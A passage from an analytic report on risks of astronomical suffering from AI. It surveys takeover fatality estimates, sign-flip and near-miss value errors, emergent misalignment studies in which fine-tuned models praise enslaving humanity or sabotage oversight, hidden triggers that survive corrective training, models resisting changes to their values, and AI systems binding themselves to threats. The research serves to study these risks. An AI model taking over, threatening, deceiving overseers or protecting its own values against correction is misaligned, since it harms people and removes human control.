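Most of the AI's economy might not need minds. Tomasik thinks that setting up a factory on an unfamiliar planet takes general intelligence, but that a finished factory could run by fixed routines, with few accidents and no hunger, conflict or predators. He quotes the philosopher Susan Schneider, who suggests that a superintelligence might do without consciousness, because people need conscious attention mainly for new tasks and a superintelligence might handle everything the way an experienced driver handles a familiar road. Tomasik is sympathetic to this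 idea, but he expects the AI to devote at least a few planets' worth of computing power to science, strategy and planning for an alien invasion.

The simulations would also be limited by computing power. Simulating even one folding protein takes a supercomputer, and Tomasik doubts that a computer smaller than a planet could simulate that planet exactly. The AI would have to simplify most things and simulate in detail only what it wanted to study. This is only slightly reassuring, because the details of an animal's brain that help to predict its behaviour may be the same ones that would make the simulation suffer.

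### Tomasik's comparison with human control

Tomasik also asks whether an uncontrolled AI would cause more suffering than a future that people control through AI. He assigns made-up scores in arbitrary units, with negative numbers for suffering.

| Source | Uncontrolled AI | Human-controlled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Worker programs and other subroutines | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
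| Strange or extreme projects | −10 | no score |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | no score | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | no score | −15 |
| Wild animals, real and simulated | no score | −3.2 |
| Finding ways to make the universe bigger or longer-lasting | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | no score | +50 |
| Sum | −210 | −228.2 |

Tomasik does not add up the scores himself, and he says they have huge error bars. Changing the −100 for valued simulations to −80 would reverse the ranking of the sums, so the difference between them is uninformative, and his reasons for the scores are more useful.

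The two futures score almost the same on worker programs and experiments, at −100 for the uncontrolled AI and −90 for people. Tomasik expects people to experiment more gently because they have empathy. But people may need more worker programs, because human values are complicated and tend to require constant computation. For example, a simulated happy life has to keep running, while a paperclip needs no further attention once it exists.

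The human future loses most of its points because people like worlds with minds in them, whereas a paperclip maker has no desire for such worlds. People might play violent games in which the monsters are conscious, or hold a simulated party in a room where spiders are eating insects on the ceiling.

The AI's score also depends on its goal. The −100 for enlarging the universe assumes that the AI wants more of something. An AI that wanted less of something, such as cancer, would prefer a smaller universe. For that AI, Tomasik suggests replacing the −100 with about +50, which would make its total −60. On these scores, the gap between these two kinds of uncontrolled AI is much larger than the gap between the paperclip maker and people.

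The human column describes a future in which many people have computing power, so it needs adjusting for an autocracy. The −15 for sadists is an average, but under an autocrat it would be close to zero if he was not a sadist and could be enormous if he was. The −100 would similarly depend on whether he liked simulated worlds and cared what happened in them.

### Why a slight aversion might be enough

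The AI considered so far is completely indifferent to people, but a real one might not be. Today's systems learn from human text and are trained to be harmless, so a successor that seized power might still care slightly about suffering. Sotala and Gloor say it seems much easier to give an AI goals that merely stop it from causing vast suffering than to give it all of human values. The Center on Long-Term Risk bases its "fail-safe" approach to AI safety on the same idea.

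Slight concern is also much more effective at preventing suffering than at creating good. Suppose using painless workers would reduce the AI's output by a millionth. If it dislikes suffering enough to accept that loss, it will use painless workers everywhere and prevent nearly all the suffering in its factories. If it also cares about human flourishing enough to give up a millionth of its resources, it will achieve only about a millionth of the possible good.

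This argument doesn't require the AI to agree deeply with us, but it does require that avoiding suffering take few resources. The AI would only have to find a painless design once, and could then use it for every worker it built. If painless workers were 5% slower, however, the AI would lose 5% of their output for as long as it used them, and a slight aversion to suffering would not be enough to make it accept that loss. Some experiments may also have no painless substitute. For example, an AI that wanted to know exactly how starving animals behave might have to simulate starving animals.

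Sotala and Gloor imagine a classical utilitarian AI that accepts Bostrom's estimate that every second of delay in colonising space loses 10<sup>14</sup> potential lives. It would dislike suffering, but might still send out robots that suffer if developing ones that don't would take too long.

If hurting people takes almost no effort or resources, a slight wish to hurt them is also enough for an AI to do it. The argument therefore assumes that slight aversions to suffering will be more common or stronger than slight attractions to it. That seems likely for an AI trained to be harmless, but it is an assumption about systems that don't exist yet.

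### Would the AI spare people?

The debate about slight concern has mostly been about whether an AI would let people live. Ryan Greenblatt estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that if misaligned AI systems take over, about 50% of people would die on average, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. He describes the piece as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

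He says an AI might kill people to gain or keep power, because it wanted them dead, or incidentally, for instance if its industry boiled the oceans. Slight concern for people matters most for incidental deaths, because preventing them would take so few resources. Keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. The AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Scanning people's brains and running them as programs might take only a trillionth.

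Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight motivation to keep people alive. It might care a little about them, or others might offer it something in return for sparing them. These could be aliens it meets later, or distant agents it never meets, if each side cooperates because it predicts that the other will. But he sees about a 20% chance that slight motivation would not be enough. The AI might be impatient, or locked in an industrial race with other AI systems, or it might never get around to such a minor aim. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that the motivation exists and is sufficient.

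Allowing for the possibility that the AI cares a great deal, he puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%. He adds about 4% for an AI that wants people dead and about 5% for the takeover itself. In a later, less optimistic comment, he raised the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people from about 25% to 35%, and thought it only 35% likely that AI systems would themselves care enough to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive.

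John Clark Levin argued in a 2026 reply that the AI would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone. People who knew the oceans were about to boil would fight back desperately, and the AI would either lose or exterminate them. He compared this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He estimated that, on average, about 89% of people would die if AI took over.

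The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2023, in a comment on Soares's post, that sparing people costs so little that even tiny preferences would determine whether an AI does it. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People would willingly spend far more on things like treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

Soares doubts that a tiny preference would work like this in an AI. He and Yudkowsky argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that giving an AI some humanlike preferences is different from giving it all our values at a low weight. An AI that cared slightly about us would therefore not necessarily give us a small share of the universe. Preferences also distort each other. Many people want to preserve nature, but given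 the chance they might remove the parasites that eat other animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve people might want to change us too. Or it might decide that nearly all life forms count equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes made the point about shares more precisely. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents just eats peaches, rather than devoting 1% of the pantry to apples. Saving Earth might require the AI to give up one galaxy out of a billion, which is a tiny share but still a whole galaxy. An AI could prefer a universe with people to the same universe without them, and still prefer the extra galaxy to the people.

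Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an agent gives up a small fraction of whatever it has, however rich it becomes. Humans often care this way, and even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. But he accepted that an AI that cared only about how matter ends up arranged would not spare us. The disagreement is therefore about which kind of caring an AI would learn in training, and experience with humans is weak evidence about that.

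### From sparing people to preventing suffering

These estimates are less informative about s-risks than they seem. Killing everyone would be a catastrophe on any ordinary view, but it would not by itself involve suffering on an astronomical scale. If all eight billion people suffered for a year before they died, the total would be eight billion years of suffering, which is horrifying but a small fraction of the few trillion years that people have lived so far. For s-risks, the estimates matter mainly as evidence of what an AI would give up for the sake of others.

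An AI could spare people and still ignore the suffering of its own worker programs. Greenblatt argues that an AI might be slightly motivated to spare people, and he tentatively attributes about 60% of that case to trade. Aliens who traded to keep humans alive would not necessarily trade for painless paperclip factories. Humans are also prominent in the AI's training data, whereas its future workers don't exist yet. Sotala and Gloor warn that an AI designed to care only about humans, or about sufficiently humanlike minds, might be indifferent to every other mind it created. Such an AI would resemble the kind ruler who ignored her digital workers.

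Wider concern might make protection less likely because it would take more resources. Another commenter on Greenblatt's notes observed that an AI which cared as much about whales and chimpanzees as about humans would have to preserve whole ecosystems. Greenblatt thought it natural for an AI to care more about humans. That would be good for humans, but concern for eight billion people would not help 10<sup>16</sup> simulated minds.

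The AI might also do the reverse and prevent suffering while killing everyone. The peach argument works against saving Earth because Earth is a single thing that the AI would have to give up a great deal to save. But suffering in factories grows with the number of factories. Suppose each worker makes a billion paperclips in its lifetime, and a painless worker would make a thousand fewer. However many factories it has, the AI will choose painless workers if it minds one worker's misery more than the loss of a thousand paperclips.

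Now suppose that sparing humanity meant making 10<sup>30</sup> fewer paperclips, or more than 10<sup>20</sup> fewer per person. An AI that would give up at most a million paperclips for each individual would build painless factories and kill all of us, presumably without pain. These numbers are invented, but they show why an AI's willingness to spare people is a poor test of whether it would prevent suffering.

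Reflection might remove an AI's slight concern for people before it did any good. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly don't expect this concern to survive once an AI starts to reflect and modify itself. Similarly, Greenblatt thinks training might leave an AI with an odd wish to do something harmful to the people now alive, but that the AI would probably come to endorse something less specific. If both views are right, reflection could weaken both slight kindness and slight malice, and leave the AI closer to the indifferent paperclip maker.

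### Would the workers feel anything?

Nobody knows which programs, if any, can suffer. Sotala and Gloor point out that if very simple algorithms can suffer, an indifferent AI is more likely to create huge numbers of sufferers by accident. If suffering requires something more specific, such as the self-model the philosopher Thomas Metzinger describes, the AI may create far fewer.

Experiments on current language models have found states that resemble pain in some ways. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, compared the internal activity of 25 models on sentences about pain with their activity on similar sentences about fear, anger or harmless sensations. They found a distinct pattern for pain in every model, including models not yet trained as assistants. The pattern responded to harm aimed at the model, but not to a user's suffering.

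The researchers then added the pattern to models from the Qwen 2.5 family. These models chose to delete a user's photos, another model or themselves in 51–94% of trials, compared with 0–5% normally. They did so even when they gained nothing by it. An animal in pain usually tries to end the pain, so this behaviour is not much like an animal's. Tagliabue and colleagues think the pattern disrupts the model's avoidance of harm more than it makes the model try to escape.

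Berg and Kaiser (2026) found behavior closer to escape in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. They added a positive or negative pattern while a model processed text about one of two meaningless "zones", switched the pattern off, and asked the model to choose a zone. In five of seven models, the hidden pattern reliably shifted the choice, even when the visible text was identical. When they gave one model tools to adjust itself, it regularly removed negative patterns, significantly more often than random ones.

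This link between hidden states and choices was nearly absent in an early version of that model. It emerged mainly when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Training workers to pursue goals might therefore give them something like aversion without anyone intending it. But the effect was about as large when the text described another person's visit to the zone, so the state seems to have represented a fact about the zone rather than the model's own feeling. Berg and Kaiser say it is unclear whether the model experiences anything.

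Even if worker programs can be conscious, they may not need pain to work efficiently. Sotala and Gloor mention the philosopher David Pearce's proposal for minds that run on "gradients of bliss", so that a mistake makes them less happy without making them suffer. Bostrom worries that anxious or unhappy minds might sometimes be more productive than happy ones.

There is little evidence, and it is mixed. *Computational Concept of the Psyche* (2026) describes an experiment in which an artificial agent had to learn a simple ball game. When avoiding negative feedback counted as much as getting positive feedback, the agent learned more slowly and sometimes failed to learn, because the negative feedback discouraged exploration. It learned reliably when positive feedback had priority. But negative feedback in a small program is only a number, and the result may not carry over to more complex minds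 or tasks.

Copies of human brains might be harder to free from pain. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) argues that disabling the pain centre of a digital copy of a human brain from the outset would probably impair the copy's ability to function. An AI that copied brains because this was the quickest way to get capable workers might therefore leave them able to feel pain. An AI that designed workers from scratch might leave pain out simply because they learned faster without it.

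## The AI with distorted human values

A paperclip-making AI has little use for minds, which limits the suffering it can cause. An AI that had learned most human values would want a universe full of minds, because nearly everything people care about involves them. If it had also learned a value wrongly, those minds might be miserable. *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) calls this a "near miss", meaning that developers almost succeed but the result is worse than if they had failed completely. It lists near misses as one of three ways AI might bring about suffering, alongside uncontrolled AI and controlled AI that goes bad.

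### How almost succeeding could be worse than failing

On his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik gives two examples. In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the brains it builds are prone to depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. In SignFlip, the AI contains a perfect description of human values, *V*, and is supposed to maximise it, but an error puts a minus sign in front of *V*, so the AI fills every galaxy it can reach with whatever people consider worst. Tomasik calls SignFlip a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. MisconfiguredMinds would contain far less suffering for its size, because nothing in it aims to cause suffering.

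A near miss can achieve more of the possible good than the paperclip maker and still cause much more suffering. Suppose an AI uses 20% of its resources to create minds with the best possible lives and 10% to create minds with wretched ones. It achieves 20% of the possible good, which is more than MacAskill expects from humanity on average. But if suffering has a weight of *w*, its universe is worth 20 − 10*w*, which is better than an empty universe only if *w* is below 2.

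Tomasik compares the risk of near misses to the Laffer curve, on which a government collects no revenue at a tax rate of 0% or 100% and the most somewhere in between. There would be no near misses if nobody tried to give an AI human values, or if everybody succeeded perfectly. Suppose that a good outcome requires an AI to care about minds and to get the details right, and that each has an independent probability *q*. The chance of a good outcome is *q*², and the chance of a near miss is *q*(1 − *q*). Raising *q* from 30% to 50% raises the chance of a good outcome from 9% to 25%, but it also raises the chance of a near miss from 21% to 25%. If *q* rises to 90%, the chance of a good outcome rises to 81% and the chance of a near miss falls to 9%. Nobody knows which side of the peak AI developers are on. Tomasik therefore suggests working on near misses directly, rather than trying to increase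 or decrease alignment research as a whole.

Teaching an AI to oppose suffering might do more harm than good, because the AI could end up with the goal reversed. Little would be lost if an AI meant to make something rare, such as paperclips, prevented it instead, but an AI that promoted suffering could create far more than would otherwise exist. Tomasik supposes that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. An AI that opposed suffering could at best remove that millionth, while an AI with the reversed goal would produce as much suffering as it could. On these numbers, if the chance of a reversal is more than one in a million, it would be better if the AI never learned to care about suffering. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and has no settled view on whether its conclusion is right. But it complicates the asymmetry claim, because if the badness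 of agony is the part of morality that different minds learn most reliably, it is also the part most reliably reversed in an AI with flipped values.

Caring about more kinds of beings has a similar drawback. An AI would build a universe of misconfigured cows only if somebody had taught it to value cows. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a person about 85 billion, so the AI might be able to simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one person. Anyone who thinks a cow's misery matters more than a twenty-eighth as much as a person's should therefore consider this universe worse than one of misconfigured people.

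Small near misses already happen among people. Some Buddhists buy captive animals to set them free, and Tomasik cites reports that this has become a business. Concern for the birds creates demand for captive ones, so hunters trap them for the release ceremonies, keep them in appalling conditions, and wait nearby to catch them again afterward.

However, Tomasik doesn't think near misses are obviously worse than other outcomes. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might understand enough of human values to avoid simulating torture or creatures being eaten alive, whereas a paperclip maker would have no inhibition about either. An AI with a garbled idea of sentience might also create fewer beings that can feel. His strongest reason for worrying about near misses is that a few, those resembling SignFlip, would be so terrible that they could matter even if very unlikely.

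Whether reflection would help depends on the mistake. An AI that wants its creatures to be happy in the ordinary sense will eventually notice that they are depressed and redesign them, but one that wants them to match its own faulty template won't count their depression as a failure. The flipped AI would surely come to understand what its makers had intended, as Tomasik says, but it might not care.

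A human autocrat could also suffer a near miss, since he would rely on an AI to carry out his wishes. But he could look at the depressed creatures and order the AI to start again, provided it still obeyed him. Tomasik also expects human values to drift less dangerously than an AI's, because people have similar brains and share basic instincts that rule out most of the worst aims. He makes an exception for the belief that most of humanity deserves eternal torture.

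### Keeping away from fates worse than death

*Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, proposes a precaution against outcomes like SignFlip. It calls a risk *hyperexistential* if the outcome would be worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. The precaution is for developers to choose designs that are very different from any design with such an outcome. An AI that maximises *V* breaks this rule because a single change would make it maximise −*V*.

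The developers could add a decoy term, *W*, to the AI's goals to limit the harm if the sign flipped. *W* would make the worst possible event the appearance of a certain meaningless string on a piece of paper. An AI whose sign had flipped would then cover the universe with these pieces of paper, which would be no worse than covering it with paperclips. But an AI whose sign had not flipped would realise that nobody would ever write the string unless *W* singled it out. The easiest way to prevent the event would be to leave *W* out when designing its successor, which would leave the successor unprotected against a sign flip. The developers could instead choose an event that happens occasionally anyway, but they would have to set its weight so that the AI spent only a little effort on preventing it.

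Arbital recommends leaving the dangerous information out of early systems altogether. Such an AI would have a limited task and would avoid side effects in general, except those its operators approved. The people labelling examples for it would give death and anything worse the same label. If something went wrong, the AI might still kill everyone, but no simple error would make it aim for torture, because its goals would not distinguish torture from death.

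This precaution is feasible because few AI designs would seek out fates worse than death, such as torture, and developers can choose designs that are very different from those. They can't keep the same distance from designs that would destroy the world, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is unavoidably similar to one that would destroy it. Developers can only try to prevent the errors that would turn one into the other, just as designers of calculators make sure that 17 + 17 doesn't come out as −34.

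Readers of the article raised two objections. First, an AI that cannot distinguish death from worse fates would not care which it caused if it had to choose, and would not help a dying person who begged for death. Second, it may be impossible to teach an AI what people value without teaching it what they disvalue. For example, to learn that someone values being free of pain, the AI has to compare that state with being in pain.

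The precaution also conflicts with the hope that a slight aversion to suffering would make an AI use workers that feel no pain. An AI can't have that aversion unless its goals distinguish suffering from other things. If developers leave suffering out, they protect us from an AI that seeks suffering because of a flipped sign, but they may get the indifferent AI, which causes suffering as a by-product. The precaution may also come too late for language models, which learn from an enormous amount of writing about what people dread. A model can represent what people dread without aiming at it, so the risk depends on how easily training could turn that representation into an aim.

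### The flipped sign of 2019

Something like SignFlip once happened at OpenAI, on a very small scale. Researchers were training a language model to continue passages in ways that people liked. People compared samples, and a separate reward model learned to predict their judgements as a score, *r*. The language model then learned to write text with higher scores. To keep the text natural, the researchers subtracted a penalty, so the model maximised *r* − *βK*, where *K* measures how far the model's writing has moved from its original style and *β* is the weight of the penalty.

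*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) reports that a change to the code introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Normally this would have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model in effect maximised −*r* − *βK*. It was being trained to produce the text that people would rate lowest, while still writing natural English. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and didn't discover the problem until training had finished. They suggested letting any rater stop training, just as workers at Toyota can pull a cord to halt the production line.

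This was a harmless accident with a model that is now very old, so it is weak evidence of how likely a flip would be in a powerful AI. But it illustrates the near-miss argument. The model could find the worst text only because the researchers had taught the reward model what people dislike. It wrote explicit text, rather than something crueller, because they had told the raters to mark explicit text down. This fits Arbital's advice not to give the worst things their own label.

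Bad data can have a similar effect without any bug. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that training a modern reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one domain also inverted its preferences in seven other domains. The same data had a less complete effect on the underlying language model. Reward models help train most modern language models, so an inverted one could pass its preferences on to them.

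### From insecure code to cruel aims

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a language model can start to produce text expressing cruel and domineering aims after training that mentions no such aims. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. According to Nature Asia's summary of their 2026 article in *Nature*, the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a chosen set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. When asked for philosophical reflections, it sometimes answered that AI should enslave humanity. Other answers praised Nazis or suggested that users electrocute themselves. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment* and also found it in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model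 from Alibaba.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the experiment's two controls. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. So the flaws alone did not seem to be enough to cause it. It also seemed to matter that the answers looked like the work of someone willing to harm the user.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They wrote correct and incorrect answers to questions about health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. Training GPT-4o on the incorrect answers in any one of these subjects made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about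 cars suggested robbing a bank. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones. The researchers also found emergent misalignment in o3-mini, a reasoning model, when they rewarded it for wrong answers, and in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

Their explanation is that a model's first training text teaches it to imitate many kinds of people, including nasty ones. Training on bad advice then strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other traits. To test this, Wang and colleagues broke the model's internal activity down into millions of features and looked for those that had become more active. One, which they call the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Some of the reasoning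 models mentioned a "bad boy persona" while working out their answers.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They measured how close various questions were to the bad training data inside the model before it was retrained. The closer a question was, the more evil the retrained model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness across 12 combinations of model and data. Models that were only told to play an evil character did not show this pattern. Rewriting insecure code as advice also changed how much misalignment it caused, and rewriting bad medical advice as code greatly reduced the misalignment.

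If bad training selects a character, an AI that has taken over might be cruel in everything it does. If the effects of bad training spread only to similar situations, the AI might be cruel only in some situations, and running a galaxy may not resemble anything in its training data.

Later work also found the effect less dependable than it first seemed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that models seemed to recover after seeing only a few good examples, but that this was largely due to differences in answer length. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 datasets and compared almost all the results with matched harmless training. They scored the change in eight kinds of bad behaviour on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible rate. The averages ranged from 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B.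 For anti-human sentiment alone, the range was 0.46 to zero.

The two newest models in that study changed least, which may be good news. But Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and the training method may have had less effect on it. Ministral's high score may partly reflect a loss of ability, since it also did worse on ordinary tests. Deception rose in every model, though only negligibly in Qwen3.8-27B.

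### Cures that hide the problem

Emergent misalignment at first looked easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, and further training on about 120 examples of secure code then reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%. Further training on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, although the advice had nothing to do with code.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, showed that such cures can hide the problem instead of removing it. They trained GPT-4o on ordinary helpful conversations mixed with insecure code, which made up 20% of the data. The model then gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when asked to answer in the form of a Python string, which resembled the insecure training data. In another experiment, 20% of the training data was fish recipes with poisonous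 ingredients. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Training on as many as 10,000 good examples after the bad ones left the same kind of hidden trigger. *Inoculation prompting* did too. In this method, developers add a statement to the bad examples that makes the behaviour acceptable, hoping the model won't conclude that it is generally bad. Similar statements could then set off the misalignment, even if they had the opposite meaning. GPT-4.1 even became misaligned after training on the educational code, which had looked like a clean control, if the test questions contained cues from that training. Dubiński and colleagues still think these methods are useful, because they often lower the rate of bad behaviour even when a trigger is present.

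This makes it hard to predict what such an AI would want after reflection. If it is kind in most conversations but cruel in those about fishing, its conclusions may depend on whether it is being kind or cruel when it starts to reflect. A takeover would also be unlike anything developers had tested, so good behavior in ordinary conversations might not be much reassurance.

### Is malice only a human problem?

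These experiments weaken Davidson's reassurance that developers will try not to train an AI to want suffering, though they don't bear on his other one, about truly alien values. The researchers trained the models to write bad code or give bad advice about cars, and never asked them to want to enslave anyone. If the persona explanation is right, the models got their malice from the villains in human text. Arbital's worry about nearby designs also looks more realistic, since a few thousand examples were enough to move a model from helpfulness to voicing cruel aims.

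But a malicious answer is weak evidence of a malicious goal. Someone who wants others to suffer will make sacrifices for it and want it in many situations. The models, however, mostly answered single questions, usually behaved well, and sometimes sounded like comic-book villains. Wang and colleagues also tried a more realistic kind of bad training, in which a model learned to cheat on real programming tasks. It became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Wanting to deceive or control people is also very different from wanting them to be in agony.

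The best evidence that a model can prefer harmful options to harmless ones comes from work on pain in language models. When Tagliabue and colleagues added their pain pattern to a 32-billion-parameter model and told it to choose between a harmful deletion and a harmless one, it chose the harmful one 94% of the time. Its accuracy on factual questions did not change, so the pattern had not just confused it. Random patterns of the same strength had much less effect. But the researchers added the pattern by hand, and nobody has shown that ordinary training would produce a lasting preference like this.

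I therefore no longer treat sadism and vengefulness as purely human risks. They still seem much more likely in a human autocrat, because we know that some people have these motives and sometimes gain power. For AI, we know only that a model can imitate these motives after surprisingly little training.

### What language models say about suffering

Without such training, language models generally treat suffering as bad. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) describes a game in which models tried to score points. In one version, the highest-scoring move came with a stated amount of pain, and in another, a lower-scoring move came with pleasure. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave up points in at least one version once the pain or pleasure was intense enough. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided even the mildest pain, but tended to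 choose points over even the most intense pleasure. This asymmetry is in the expected direction, but it is small, appears in two old models, and concerns pain that the models were told they would feel themselves.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) estimates what models value by asking them to choose between many pairs of outcomes. Larger models were more opposed to gaining power by force, which is reassuring, although a few capable models were exceptions. The models also valued some human lives more than others, and larger models were more opposed to future changes in their values. An AI with slightly wrong values might therefore want to keep them.

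Models are much less consistent about animals. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 1,003 statements, such as a customer praising a new pigskin jacket. On average, the models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist (discriminating against animals because of their species) but called only 34% of them morally wrong. They condemned fur more often (49%) than meat (28%), as many people in Western countries do. Compared with human survey respondents, models expressed slightly less prejudice against animals but were more likely to choose to save one human over several animals. When a human and an animal had equal mental capacities, the models showed no preference between them, so they may be weighing intelligence rather than species.

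Training can widen this concern. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that when researchers trained models to associate a good assistant with compassion for animals, the compassion spread to humans and to new kinds of beings absent from the training data. This is a benign counterpart to emergent misalignment. It is also the best evidence here about digital minds, which these studies otherwise hardly cover, but a model that shows compassion for an invented being in a test question may not redesign an economy for its sake.

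Nobody seems to have directly tested whether different models agree more about harms than about goods. The closest evidence is *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), which asked models to rank the "moral foundations" that psychologists use to describe people's values. The rankings were very similar. Concerns about harm and fairness limited how much weight the models gave to loyalty, authority and purity, and purity usually came last. But models could agree that harm matters more than purity without agreeing more about what is harmful than about what is good. A proper test would be to describe terrible futures and wonderful ones in equal detail, ask many models to rank each set, and compare how closely the models agree on each.

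Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, because the models learn from much of the same text and their developers train them in similar ways. They would probably agree about many things whether or not reflection leads different minds to the same conclusions. In the study of animals, for example, models from different companies agreed closely, including in their tolerance of meat. An AI with these values would be most like the kind ruler who considers only people's interests.

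### What models do

A model's statements about suffering may not predict its behavior. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten models act as travel agents. In one test, a customer wanted an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and the model could book a bullfight, a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, or one of five other activities, such as a flamenco show. Choosing at random across all the tests would have avoided animal exploitation 65% of the time. No model did better. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest, at 64.7%, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 were at 19%.

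The test is harsh, because the researchers made the cruel option the best match for the customer's request. A model that booked the bullfight may only have been trying to please the customer. But much human cruelty to animals also comes from trying to please customers. When the instructions described a travel company that wanted to do good for people, animals and places, the rate of harmless bookings rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, or 48 on average. So the models could take animals into account, but mostly did so when someone else mentioned them.

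*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) reports a similar gap. When a goal they had been given conflicted with avoiding harm, models chose the harmful option more often if they had to act by using a software tool than if they only had to state a choice.

An AI that had taken over the world would have no customer to please, so it might stop causing the harm that comes from giving people what they ask for. But it would also have no company to remind it about animals, and without a reminder it might never think about the suffering of its own workers. We can't tell from current experiments which effect would be larger, because in nearly all of them somebody gives the model a task. It would be more informative to let a model run a large simulated economy for its own purposes and see how much output it would give up to use workers that feel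 no pain, although it might behave better in a simulation than it would with real power.

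## Rival powers and threats of suffering

So far, this report has assumed that a single ruler, human or AI, controls the world. But several powers might share it, such as two governments with obedient AI, or an AI that holds one continent and people who hold the rest. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance that advanced AI arrives in a world of several powers at 74%. These powers would have to bargain over land, energy and eventually galaxies, and a power that couldn't just take what it wanted might try threats instead.

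In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine Bob, who cares a lot about whether animals are mistreated, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she will spend on things he considers worthless. He loses the resources if he gives in, and the animals suffer if he refuses and she carries out the threat. Either way, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

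Alice isn't cruel. Hurting animals takes effort and resources, and she would do it only because Bob minds. Extreme suffering can therefore come about even though nobody values it. The Center on Long-Term Risk makes the same point about AI, which could cause an s-risk without wanting any suffering if suffering were a useful means to something else.

### Why anyone would carry out a threat

Once Bob has refused, Alice gains nothing by hurting the animals, so Bob may ignore her threat because he expects her to back down. To make him believe her, she has to bind herself in advance, for example by building a machine that will carry out the threat even if she no longer wants it to. If Bob wrongly thinks the machine is a fake, or has already bound himself never to give in, the machine will hurt the animals. This is an executed threat, a harm carried out because the threatened party did not give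 in.

Two powers can also make binding commitments at the same time. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), Anthony DiGiovanni describes two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Because each system needs time to verify what the other has done, they find out only after they have locked in demands for 120% of the resource, and neither successor can back down.

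Threats can be worth making even if they usually fail. Suppose Alice demands ten galaxies from Bob, and carrying out her threat would use up one of her own. She comes out ahead on average if he gives in more than one time in eleven, so she could gain from making such threats even if she had to carry out most of them. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies whenever creating suffering takes few resources compared with what the threatener stands to gain.

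MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that even a small risk of threats being carried out could remove much of the expected value of a world with many powers. This is clearest on views that give suffering a high weight, but it also follows from some less obvious views. Suppose there is a limit to how much happiness can add to the value of a future and a limit to how much suffering can subtract, and we count the two separately. A big enough future would probably reach both limits, even if carrying out threats took up only a small part of it. If the limits were equal, a universe of mostly happy people would then be worth no more than an empty one.

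They also say that there is little public writing on threats, partly because learning about the subject can make threats more likely, and that they have not looked into it deeply themselves. Nobody has a good estimate of how often powerful AI systems would make threats or carry them out.

### Caring about suffering makes a better target

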